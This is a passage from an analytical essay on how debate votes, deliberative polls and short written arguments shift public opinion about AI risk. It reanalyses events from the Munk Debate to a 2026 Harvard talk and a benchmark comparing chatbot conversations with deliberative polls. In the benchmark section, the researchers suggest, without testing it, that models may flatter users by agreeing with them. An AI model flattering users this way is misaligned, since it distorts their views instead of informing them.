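Another commenter suggested that the audience had begun too polarised and moved towards uncertainty after hearing unfamiliar arguments from the other side. That shift would improve the calibration of anyone who had been overconfident, but the vote did not record how confident people were. Others pointed to delivery, noting that Hanson tended to summarise Yudkowsky's last argument before answering it, while Yudkowsky did not do the same. One reader had needed at least 20 hours to read the written version of the dispute and doubted that a 90-minute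 stage debate could cover it adequately.

Some of the predictions the two men made during the debate can now be checked. Hanson thought that Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, was a promising route to AI, and that computer emulations of scanned human brains were slightly more likely to arrive before programmed AI. Both predictions now look wrong. Yudkowsky expected clever algorithms to matter far more than computing power, and guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's, but progress has depended on enormous increases in computing power. He also doubted that improvements to one AI would transfer easily to others, but most leading systems now share the same basic design, and researchers routinely reuse one another's methods.

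People who have scored the two on this record disagree about who did better. One detailed scoring put Hanson slightly ahead, but some readers would reverse several of its verdicts, partly because the original claims were vague. Even if the scorers agreed, we could learn little about the audience from the result, because so few people decided the vote. The motion itself cannot be judged until there is an intelligence explosion.

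### Intelligence Squared, 2016

In March 2016, Intelligence Squared held a debate in New York on the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program was beating the Go champion Lee Sedol at the time. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the internet critic Andrew Keen argued for the motion. Their opponents were James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Martine Rothblatt, who founded Sirius Satellite Radio.

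According to Open to Debate's transcript, 30% of the audience voted for the motion before the debate, 41% voted against and 29% were undecided. Afterward, 59% were for and 30% against, which leaves 11% undecided. At least 29% of the audience must have changed their answer. Among decided voters, support for the motion rose 24 points, from 42% to 66%. Drutman found a median gain of 15.3 points for the winning side in science and technology debates.

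The smaller camp outgained the larger by 40 points, which is more than equal rates of switching can explain. If the undecided had split evenly, the difference could have been at most 22 points, even if everyone on both sides had switched. Lanier and Keen either persuaded people at a higher rate than their opponents did or benefited from something other than persuasion.

The motion's wording may explain some of the swing. It contained a negative, so people who trusted AI had to vote against it, and Donvan warned the audience before both votes to be careful. A transhumanist who was in the audience recalled in an article for IEET that the double negative caused confusion, and suggested that some people had voted the wrong way the first time and corrected themselves later. This is partly a supporter's explanation for a defeat, since the writer thought Hughes and Rothblatt had the better arguments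 and Hughes ran the institute that published the article. Confusion also probably doesn't explain the whole swing. If a tenth of the audience had meant to vote for the motion and pressed the wrong key the first time, the true starting figures would have been 40% for and 31% against, and the motion would still have gained 19 points. A table of how individual votes changed would help, and the organisers may have one.

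It is also unclear what the winners persuaded people of. Lanier said it would be crazy to deny the promise of the science, and that he could only argue against the fantasies that had grown up around it. In closing, Keen told the audience that the debate was about the other team's ideology, not AI or its potential. Scientific American summed up the question in the title *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?* Vice's reporter voted for AI before the debate and against it afterwards, no longer convinced that it would save the world in any meaningful way. A person could make that judgement about hype whether they thought the risk of extinction was high, low or not worth discussing. IEET's writer noted that Lanier had mocked Terminator scenarios, which might have made some listeners less afraid of AI even as they voted not to trust it.

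Unlike the audience in the room, the online audience voted against the motion. Vice reports 57 votes for and 87 against, or 40% to 60%, which is close to the 42% to 58% split among decided voters in the room before the debate. Online viewers may have found the speakers less persuasive, or some may have voted without watching. They may also have started with more faith in AI and changed their views a lot. Because Vice gives only one online count, from 144 self-selected voters, the online result can't confirm or contradict the swing in the room.

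### The Munk Debate, 2023

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Toronto series, held a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Each speaker gave a six-minute opening and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements.

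The first vote was 67% for and 33% against. The organisers also asked whether people might change their minds during the debate, and 92% said yes, which the moderator called a possible record. Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. The number of people who replied is unknown.

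Published results of the debate differ. The video ends with 61% for and 39% against, a swing of 6 points. The organisers later posted 64% and 36% on their website and stated that the opponents had won by a 4% gain. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* also gives 4%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) now lists the swing as 3 points against the motion.

The 3-point and 4-point drops are compatible because of rounding. If support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, the drop would be 3.8 points, which rounds to 4, but the rounded shares of 67% and 64% would differ by 3. Rounding can't explain the 61%, which was most likely an early count of the emails. The 64% is the better figure because it came later and the organisers still stand by the 3-point swing.

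A notice that Munk Debates (2023) posted six days after the event said that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. This confuses swing with turnover. Three percent is the smallest number of people who could have changed sides. The largest is 69%, which would happen if all 33 opponents in every hundred became supporters and 36 of the 67 supporters became opponents. Somewhere in between is the case in which both teams were equally persuasive:

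| Reported fall in support | Share of each camp that would have to switch |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 9% |
| 4 points | 12% |
| 6 points | 18% |

If 9% of each side had switched, about 6 in every 100 audience members would have left the majority and 3 would have joined it. LeCun and Mitchell would then have won under the rule, even though they and Bengio and Tegmark had persuaded the same share of their opponents.

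It is also possible that nobody changed their mind. If half of the opponents answered the email but only 44% of the supporters did, the second vote would have come out at 64% to 36% with every opinion unchanged. People who thought their side had won the debate might well have been slightly more likely to reply. Von Wendt suspected that the real shift was larger than the official one, because a show of hands among people seated behind the stage looked close to a tie. But those people may not have resembled the rest of the audience, and nobody counted their hands before the debate.

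People answered the email ballot some time after the closing speeches, which was an accidental advantage. If debate effects fade as quickly as research on election debates suggests, part of the swing may have faded before they voted.

### What the Munk audience voted on

LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too far off to take seriously as a danger, while LeCun thought it was coming but that people would build it safely. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a later commentary, argues that this split left LeCun's position without a full defence. The split also meant that a vote against the motion could express either belief, though the two are hard to hold together. Someone who arrived thinking powerful AI was a fantasy and left thinking it was near but manageable would have voted against the motion both times, despite completely changing their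 view of the future.

The word "threat" was also ambiguous. LeCun mainly argued that nobody would be stupid enough to build a dangerous superintelligence, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the danger so that they would work to prevent it. Similarly, people could reasonably disagree about whether fire "poses a threat" to a city that rarely burns because it has a good fire brigade. The motion also didn't specify a probability or a date, so a listener who put the risk at 2% would have had to guess which way to vote. Tegmark considered anything above 10% high enough for concern. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, and Mitchell declined to give a number.

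Supporters of each side explained the result in ways that favoured their own. Von Wendt, who admits he is heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, thought they had a much stronger case but that newcomers would find it hard to follow, while Mitchell's replies, such as that people have always feared new technology, were familiar to everyone. He also speculated that her flat dismissal of the risk made LeCun look like a moderate, and suggested pairing Bengio with somebody more extreme, such as Yudkowsky, next time. On the podcast MLST, by contrast, Tim Scarfe and David Foster found the case for the motion largely speculative and said that Tegmark had offered no credible mechanism by which AI would cause extinction.

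Neither account fully explains the result. If Bengio and Tegmark's arguments were so much better, it is odd that they gained no support from an audience in which 92% said they were open to persuasion. But nearly two-thirds of respondents still accepted the motion after hearing capable opponents call those arguments mere speculation, which is odd if the opponents were right. The swing was small and came from an email ballot with an unknown response rate, so the arguments may not have caused it.

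One of von Wendt's readers thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but still moved towards Bengio, because those two had said only things the reader already knew and agreed with. Caplan's account of debates would predict this. Even a sincere change of vote can therefore go against the side the voter thinks argued better.

The comments also give a little evidence about how well viewers understood the debate. Von Wendt made a table of each speaker's positions and listed 10% to 50% as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. Bengio wrote to correct him, explaining that the figure was the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. If an interested and sympathetic viewer could confuse those two claims, much of the audience could have as well. A few factual questions after the debate would have shown how common the mistake was.

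One reader also admired LeCun's prediction that large language models would soon become obsolete, because it was at least concrete. More than three years later, the leading AI systems are still language models, so the prediction looks poor, although "soon" has no fixed date. He could still be right that people will keep AI under control, but anyone who voted with him because he seemed to understand where the technology was going now has some reason to reconsider.

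### The Harvard talk, 2026

The Harvard event on 11 March 2026 had no opposing team. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then led a conversation of about 35 minutes and raised objections gathered beforehand from academics and AI safety researchers. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

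About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 across the two. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability of existential risk, and the analysis used the midpoint of each range, so individual changes can look larger or smaller than they were. A move from 59% to 61% counts as 20 points, and a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change. After the event, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The average rose by 6.4 points, to 56.9%.

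How far people moved depended on how much they said they already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One of the 89 respondents had heard nothing about AI risk before. Confidence rose most among people who had heard a little, by 0.80 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.30 across all respondents. Agreement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, going from 93% beforehand to 96% afterwards, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

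Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections raised in the conversation. That is possible, but only two of the ten experts moved. Even if experts had been exactly as likely to move up as people who knew "a great deal", there would have been an 8% chance that none of the ten would.

### Were these belief updates?

Kestin and Soares base their belief-update reading partly on the link between rising estimates and rising confidence, but the correlation was modest, at 0.29.

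Something at the event did push people in one direction. If they had been ticking boxes at random, as some undecided voters may do in Oxford-style debates, about as many would have moved down as up, and the chance of 29 or more rises among 35 changes would be about 1 in 17,000.

The strength of the argument may not explain the result. Both people on stage co-wrote the study, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that respondents may have wanted to give the answer the speaker was hoping for. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. The study also had no control group, and no second audience heard an equally able sceptic, so the effect of the arguments is hard to separate from the effect of the speaker or of being in the room.

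The missing respondents are a smaller problem. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, perhaps because they left early or lost interest. If none of them changed their estimate, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The increase would disappear only if many of the 40 had lowered their estimates.

The best evidence for the paper's interpretation is that newcomers, who had the most unfamiliar arguments to take into account, responded most. However, newcomers are also least able to spot a weak argument, so a skilful but misleading speaker would produce the same pattern.

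The groups' final estimates fit the belief-update reading less well. Familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the event. Afterwards, people who had known less gave higher estimates, and Kestin and Soares conclude that the event created the difference. If newcomers and experts started with the same estimates, the averages in the table would put newcomers about 16 points above the experts at the end. If the talk had simply brought newcomers up to date, we would expect their estimates to end up near those of people who already knew the arguments, but they moved away from them.

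By one weak measure of accuracy, closeness to the views of better-informed people, the event made newcomers less accurate. The measure is weak here because the "experts" were ten audience members who chose that label for themselves, in a question the survey asked only after the talk. People who have known about a subject for years can also be slow to change their minds, so the newcomers may have been right to move further. The survey shows more clearly that the people who knew least gained the most confidence, after about an hour with one main speaker.

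### Comparing the events

The side that started ahead lost ground in all three votes. Based on Intelligence Squared's record, we would expect this on most subjects, so we can learn little about AI from it.

Support for Yudkowsky's position fell by a few points at Jane Street, where an opponent had equal time, as did support for the case for existential risk at the Munk Debate. Estimates of the risk rose at Harvard, where Yudkowsky's co-author faced a host instead of a rival. Perhaps a committed opponent supplies objections that a host only mentions, but the events also differed in date and audience. They took place over 15 years in which AI changed enormously, and the audiences were traders, debate enthusiasts and people who had chosen to hear about a particular book. Testing the effect of an opponent would require randomly assigning people to hear the same advocate with or without one.

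The questions also differed too much for anyone to average the results. A Harvard respondent who put the risk at 15% chose the second-lowest range available, but the same person at the Munk Debate could easily have voted with the majority that AI poses an existential threat. The 64% at the Munk Debate is the share of people who supported the motion, while the 57% at Harvard is an average probability. Other motions hardly concern extinction. The Cambridge Union's 2019 debate, in which IBM's Project Debater software assisted both teams, was on the proposition that AI would do more harm than good (Fortune, 2019), which a voter could accept because of job losses alone.

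More recent events have combined several claims in one question. In the Soho Forum's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2023), the philosopher Susan Schneider and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe debated whether AI threatens humanity's survival and government must actively address it. Someone who feared AI but distrusted regulators would have had to vote against. In June 2026 LSE invited an audience to decide whether AI would improve daily life, safeguard the planet and save humanity. A swing in the vote on either question would not show which claims people had changed their minds about.

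Some prominent participants in the argument over AI risk don't expect in-person debates to settle it. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander publicly challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate on AI. Pinker replied with an open letter that listed his reasons for thinking AI might not be so dangerous. He also said that in-person debates seemed confrontational and not truth-seeking. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) joked that he had proposed a debate because he thought Pinker's writing on the subject was dishonourable and California law did not allow a duel, but he agreed with Pinker about debates.

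## Do deliberative polls lead to better-informed views on AI?

A debate audience has to judge an unfamiliar subject in about two hours, mostly by listening. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, invented the deliberative poll to give people more help. He began developing it in the late 1980s as an improvement on ordinary polls, which often record opinions people have barely thought about, and ran the first one in Britain in 1994 (Colorado Politics, 2026). According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, the aim is to show what the whole public would think under good conditions.

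### How a deliberative poll works

After the first survey, organisers set part of the random sample aside as a control group. The rest receive a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee has checked for balance. They then join randomly assigned small groups. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Stanford's online platform, which most of the polls on AI have used. Each group has 5 to 12 people, and software runs a speaking queue with turns of up to 45 seconds. It also prompts quiet members and intervenes if people are rude. Each group drafts questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. After the last panel, both the participants and the control group answer the original survey again.

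Deliberative polls avoid several problems with debate votes. There is no winner, so participants gain nothing by misreporting their first opinion. They can ask about anything they did not understand. They usually rate dozens of separate proposals from 0 to 10 and can answer "no opinion", so the poll can record a small change of view without counting it as a conversion. The control group shows how much answers change when people take the same survey twice without deliberating, which the Intelligence Squared votes cannot show.

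Sampling is less random in practice than in theory. For a 2023 forum on chatbots that the technology company Meta ran with Stanford, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels. About a third said they were interested, and 1,545, or 9.4% of those interviewed, eventually took part (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Weighting can correct for age and education, but not for willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. Selection also differed between the two groups. About 74% of the people assigned to the control group finished, compared with 39% of those invited to deliberate, because controls only had to fill in a second survey.

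Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, drew their poll's sample from Norway's population register, which is about the best list available. But only 207 of the 24,001 people sampled took part, according to the paper's supplement, and 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 36% of non-participants. Samples like this still represent the public much better than a theatre audience does.

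### What organisers have asked about AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run or helped to run most of the AI polls:

| Poll | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2022 | 118 on AI, 89 controls | AI in welfare, refugee and parole decisions |
| Brazil, Germany, Spain and US, October 2023 | 1,545, with 1,108 controls | How chatbots should behave |
| Taiwan, March 2024 | 447 | Using AI against false information |
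| US, October 2025 | 202 national and 52 from Colorado, with 273 and 67 controls | Colorado's AI law |
| US and India, November 2025 | 503 | AI agents, which act on a user's behalf |
| US, November 2025 | 319, with a control group | AI glasses |

None of these agendas included the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The Colorado law covers algorithms that help decide who gets a job, medical care or housing, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* notes that the law does not deal with generative AI. The lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists four questions, all about what large platforms should do and who should supervise them. The Colorado sample was also small, at 52 people, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

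Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in the forum on agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, though they became more open to these if the user had to approve the final step. These preferences are useful to a company designing a product, but they can't be judged right or wrong. Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* describes the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence, which brought 40 randomly selected residents together over eight days. It was a citizens' assembly, and 40 people are too few to measure a modest shift in opinion.

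The polls therefore give some evidence about whether the format teaches people about AI, but nobody has tested whether it would improve their estimates of existential risk.

### What participants learned

At Meta's 2023 forum, organisers gave participants a five-question quiz before and after the event. The briefing contained all the answers. These are the percentages who answered correctly, from Chang and colleagues:

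| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way of using chatbots | 40 → 45 | 40 → 45 | 60 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| Challenges of using them | 23 → 26 | 31 → 43 | 33 → 47 | 51 → 63 |
| How they work | 38 → 37 | 44 → 49 | 41 → 47 | 30 → 37 |
| What "hallucination" means | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |
| What data language models train on | 23 → 27 | 28 → 41 | 13 → 21 | 20 → 24 |

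Average knowledge scores rose by about 11 points in Germany, 9 in Spain and the US, and 4 in Brazil, but remained low. After a weekend of deliberation, the American participants answered half the questions correctly on average, and three-quarters of them could not say what data language models train on.

Some of the gain in scores may not reflect learning. Only people who deliberated were scored, so we can't tell how much scores would have risen just from taking the same quiz twice. Chang and colleagues found that, on questions with a single right answer, scores rose most where fewer people chose "don't know". They interpret this as a sign that participants were acquiring new knowledge and not just replacing false beliefs. But people may also have become more willing to guess. If 20 in every hundred people switched from "don't know" to a random choice among four answers, about five more would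 be right and 15 more would be wrong. The score would rise even though most of the new answers were wrong.

Guessing could explain a gain of five points, but not the gains in Germany on the question about hallucination. With a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, a rise of 20 points would require about 80 people in every hundred to switch from "don't know" to a guess, and only 60 lacked the right answer at first. Many people therefore learned the right answer to at least that question.

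The Norwegian participants rated their own knowledge instead of taking a quiz. Compared with the control group, their ratings rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale for AI, and by about 0.5 for how officials currently settle refugees and choose which people on sick leave to call to a meeting. Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI* explains that the control group also spent the day deliberating, but about capturing and storing carbon dioxide. The difference therefore can't come from the pleasure of being consulted or from five hours of conversation with strangers. However, self-rated knowledge is closer to confidence than to accuracy, because anyone who has just spent five hours on a subject will probably feel better informed about it, whether or not what they heard was true.

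Support for using AI also rose by 0.85 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale, relative to the controls. On parole, the average went from slightly against (3.6) to slightly in favour (4.5). Arnesen and colleagues link the greater support to greater knowledge. But the event raised both, and a one-sided briefing could have done the same.

### A rise in every country

The share of participants who said AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after deliberation in each of ten national samples at three Meta forums between 2023 and 2025 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The increases ranged from 1 percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. In the US, the share rose from 50% to 54% in 2023 and, among different people, from 38% to 47% in 2025.

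This is the kind of repeated, predictable movement that should not occur under conservation of expected evidence. If deliberation were equally likely to move people up or down, all ten samples would rise about once in a thousand times. The samples are not really independent, since the same laboratory and company organised them all, and they measure a share of people rather than an average probability. Still, anyone who watched the first few forums could have guessed the direction of the rest. Either the public starts out too pessimistic about what AI does for them, or the events leave people too optimistic.

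First-hand experience with AI tools may explain some of the rise. In 2023, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar went from 60% to 71% between the two surveys, so some people had apparently tried one in the meantime. That experience is a good reason to change one's mind about whether a tool is useful, but it is much less relevant to whether future systems will be safe.

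A less innocent explanation is that Meta sells AI products and had an interest in the result. The forum on glasses counts against the crudest version of this explanation, that the forums worked as advertisements. Participants became more positive about AI in general, but opposition to glasses that automatically decide what to record rose from 55% to 73%, and support for having no rules on the use of glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%.

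### Who changed their minds

Most of that 18-point rise in opposition came from people who had not taken a side. The share who didn't know or gave no answer fell by 9 points and the share in the middle fell by 6, while support for the always-recording glasses fell by only 2. Much of what looks like people changing their minds at a deliberative poll is people forming an opinion for the first time. At the 2023 forum, "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among people who deliberated, but only from 8.3% to 8.2% among the controls.

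People who knew less about AI also seem to have changed their views more. Alice Siu, the Stanford laboratory's associate director, said in an account from Stanford CDDRL that the shift towards a positive view was especially notable among people previously unfamiliar with AI. Newcomers changed their views most at the Harvard talk as well, but there they became more worried. These opposite shifts suggest that newcomers' views of AI depend a good deal on what they hear.

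Goyal and colleagues measured whether participants' views changed relative to one another. A change in the average doesn't show this, because if everyone in a group moves up by two points, the average changes but their order stays the same. For every pair of participants, the researchers checked whether the one who was more favourable to a proposal before the event was still more favourable afterwards. Kendall's rank correlation summarises these comparisons as the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed it. It equals 1 if every pair kept its order and 0 if half of them reversed.

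At the 2023 forum, the median correlation between people's first and second answers across 44 questions was 0.327 for those who deliberated and 0.385 for controls, who only answered the survey twice. The correlation was lower with deliberation on 41 of the 44 questions. Goyal and colleagues take this as evidence of genuine reconsideration. The difference is too consistent to be chance, but it is small. When participants are ranked by their answers, about 34 in every hundred pairs switched order after deliberation, compared with about 31 among controls, so around nine-tenths of the apparent reshuffling happened without any deliberation.

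Random switching could also explain much of the turnover in debate votes, but a three-way vote differs too much from an eleven-point scale for us to apply the nine-tenths figure directly.

### What moves a group

Goyal and colleagues studied what kind of discussion changes people's minds, using transcripts from a 2021 poll of students from 38 American colleges. The poll covered electing presidents, climate jobs and taxes, but not AI. The transcripts contained 6,232 statements from 116 small groups. A language model rated each statement from 0 to 2 for whether it supported or opposed the proposal, and from 1 to 5 each for justification and novelty. Four people checked a sample of the support ratings, and the model matched the human consensus at least as well as individual people did.

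Groups moved in the direction of what their members said. If statements in one group averaged one point more supportive than in another, its average opinion rose 1.6 points more on the 0-to-10 scale. This difference grew to about 2.1 points when justification was one point above average and shrank to about 1.1 when it was one point below. Novel statements had no detectable extra effect.

The direction of cause is uncertain, because people who had already changed their minds while reading the briefing would then have spoken in favour. Goyal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the members who said nothing about the proposal under discussion, about 28% of the total, and found the same pattern. Since everyone read the same briefing and was randomly assigned to a group, this is fairly good evidence that listeners respond to what they hear.

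Giving reasons helped in this study and novelty did not, but this only partly answers Caplan's complaint that debates reward points that are new and instantly appealing. A statement counted as justified if it included examples or anecdotes to support its point. Nobody checked whether statements were correct, so a vivid but false anecdote would score well. "Novelty" meant new to the group's discussion, while Caplan was talking about arguments that listeners had never met. A briefing that covers both sides in advance might remove most of that kind of surprise, which would be an advantage over a stage debate.

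The contrast between justification and novelty is also weaker than it sounds, because the estimate for novelty is so imprecise that its true effect could be almost as large as the estimated effect of justification. Goyal and colleagues warn that they may need a better measure of novelty. Their advice that organisers encourage people to give reasons is sensible, but it rests on one poll without a control group.

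### Like-minded groups, briefings and time

The best-known objection to deliberation is that discussion can make people more extreme, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called group polarisation. He, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had separate groups from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and conservative Colorado Springs discuss subjects including climate change. Afterwards, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. People in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for what they already think, and may also adjust their views to fit in with the group.

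People are sometimes right to hold more extreme views after a discussion. If five people each have separate evidence that a bridge is unsafe, they should all be more worried after sharing it. But if they are all repeating the same newspaper article, becoming more worried is a mistake, because they are counting one piece of evidence five times. People who discuss AI risk after reading the same few authors are in obvious danger of making this mistake.

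Fishkin replies that his groups are different because organisers assign people at random, so most groups contain some disagreement, and because the briefing gives everyone both sides' arguments. The evidence on party divisions supports him. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, reanalysed four American deliberative polls and found that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Results vary more for disagreement in general. At the 2023 forum on chatbots, opinions became more spread out on only 4 of 44 questions. At an earlier Meta forum, on bullying in virtual reality, this happened on 28 of 71 questions, compared with 2 in the control group. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of eighty papers on all kinds of deliberation, about half of which found more polarisation and half less.

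The influence of the briefing's writers is probably a bigger worry for accuracy. At the 2023 forum, the committee that vetted the briefing also supplied many of the experts who answered questions. At the forum on glasses, 57% of participants used a chatbot that could draw only on the briefing. Participants had few other places to find anything the briefing left out.

In a deliberative poll on AI risk, most of the dispute would be over how to write the briefing. A briefing that opened with the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% would probably leave people with lower estimates than one that opened with Irving's 50%, and both figures are real. Including both would be fairer, but someone would still have to decide how much space to give each. Organizers could measure the effect of such choices by having two competent teams write separate briefings and giving each to a random half of the sample.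 If the two halves ended with very different estimates, the results would reflect the writers' choices more than the public's considered view.

It is also unclear whether these effects last. In Norway and at the Meta forums, participants took the second survey at the end of the event, when they remembered the most. The main evidence that deliberation can have lasting effects comes from America in One Room, a 2019 national poll that Fishkin helped run on immigration, the economy and other issues. About a year later, he and his colleagues found that participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. But this result concerns political engagement, and people can stay engaged while forgetting what they learned. A quiz on hallucinations and training data a year later would be an inexpensive way to test what participants in the AI polls remember.

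### Deliberation as a standard for good influence

Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls as a standard for judging other kinds of influence. A language model that changes someone's mind may be informing or manipulating them, and it is hard to tell which without taking a side on the issue. Their benchmark, DeliberationBench, avoids taking a side by measuring whether the model shifts people's views in the same direction as a deliberative poll on the same proposal did.

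The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 proposals from the four polls. Half the topics were about chatbots, and the others were about climate, voting, taxes and benefits. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with one of six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The rest talked to a model about travel. The conversations on policy lasted about ten minutes, and participants gave their opinions before and after.

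Proposals that had gained support in a deliberative poll also tended to gain support in the conversations. A link this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time for the general political questions and 1% for the questions on chatbots. The link did not appear among people who had talked about travel. All six models had similar effects, although participants enjoyed some much more than others.

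The conversations resembled the polls only in their effect on average opinions. The polls brought opinions closer together, whereas opinions spread out slightly after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. The gap between the parties did not shrink either. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may flatter users by agreeing with them, which a stranger from the other party is less likely to do, but they did not test this.

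Hewitt and colleagues call the benchmark procedural, and defend it on the grounds that people who disagree about policy can still agree that deliberation is a fair way to change minds. They do not claim that agreement with a deliberative poll shows that a model is leading people towards the truth. Most of the 65 proposals could not support that claim, because there is no established correct answer to questions such as whether the government should give every adult $1,000 a month.

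The polls and the language models could agree because both pass on relevant facts, or because they share a source. Language models learn from much of the same writing that experts use to prepare briefings, so any error common among experts would probably appear in both. If they do share a source, their agreement is not independent evidence that either is accurate.

A fair deliberative process can make people's forecasts less accurate. Suppose organisers had held a deliberative poll in 2022 on whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. A fair briefing would have included forecasts from that year's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and subject experts both put the chance below 10%. Participants would have questioned members of both groups. Someone who lowered their estimate from 50% to 5% would have been responding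 sensibly, but AI did reach gold-medal level, so their Brier score would have worsened from 0.25 to 0.90. A language model that persuaded its users to raise their estimates to 80% would have failed the benchmark, even though their forecasts would have been more accurate.

People who know little about a subject normally do well to follow informed opinion, and one missed forecast does not mean that deliberation usually misleads. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model may sometimes influence people better than a poll would. They recommend investigating large differences case by case and advise against training models to match the benchmark.

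Fairness may be enough for questions such as who should control the camera in a pair of glasses, where a government or company mostly needs to know the public's considered preferences. But even after impeccable deliberation, the public could be wrong about the probability of extinction. Researchers could test whether deliberation improves accuracy on factual questions about AI by running a deliberative poll on forecasts that resolve within a year or two and comparing the participants' Brier scores with those of a control group.

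## Does persuasion about AI risk favour the truth?

Few people will take part in a deliberative poll. Most hear about AI risk from a headline, an essay or a person who has already taken a side. One-sided persuasion could still make the public more accurate over time if true conclusions were easier to argue for than false ones. If they are not, public opinion will tend to follow whichever side argues most.

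Experiments on AI risk can show only whether an argument changes people's estimates. To test whether persuasion favours the truth, researchers have had to use topics with known answers, mostly conspiracy theories and reasoning puzzles.

### Short arguments about AI risk

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

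In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 points, compared with 6.4 points at Harvard after an hour with a speaker. If people had raised or lowered their estimates at random, a gap at least this large between the number who raised and the number who lowered them would appear about 7% of the time, so the poll is only weak evidence that the arguments changed anyone's estimate.

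By contrast, in the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 80 polls. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. The rounds surveyed different people at different times, so something else may also have changed, but the counterarguments are the obvious explanation.

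Many of those who lowered their estimates also said they found the argument fairly compelling. By Demski's rule, someone who expects a strong argument for danger, and gets one with several objections attached, may reasonably find it compelling and still become less worried. But the counterarguments came last and nobody answered them, so people may simply have leaned towards whatever they read most recently.

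One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling argument, yet only two arguments did less to raise their estimates. People's ratings of an argument are therefore a poor guide to whether it gave them reason to change their minds. The control also provides a baseline for the 1.3 points, but with about 45 people per argument, the difference is hard to measure.

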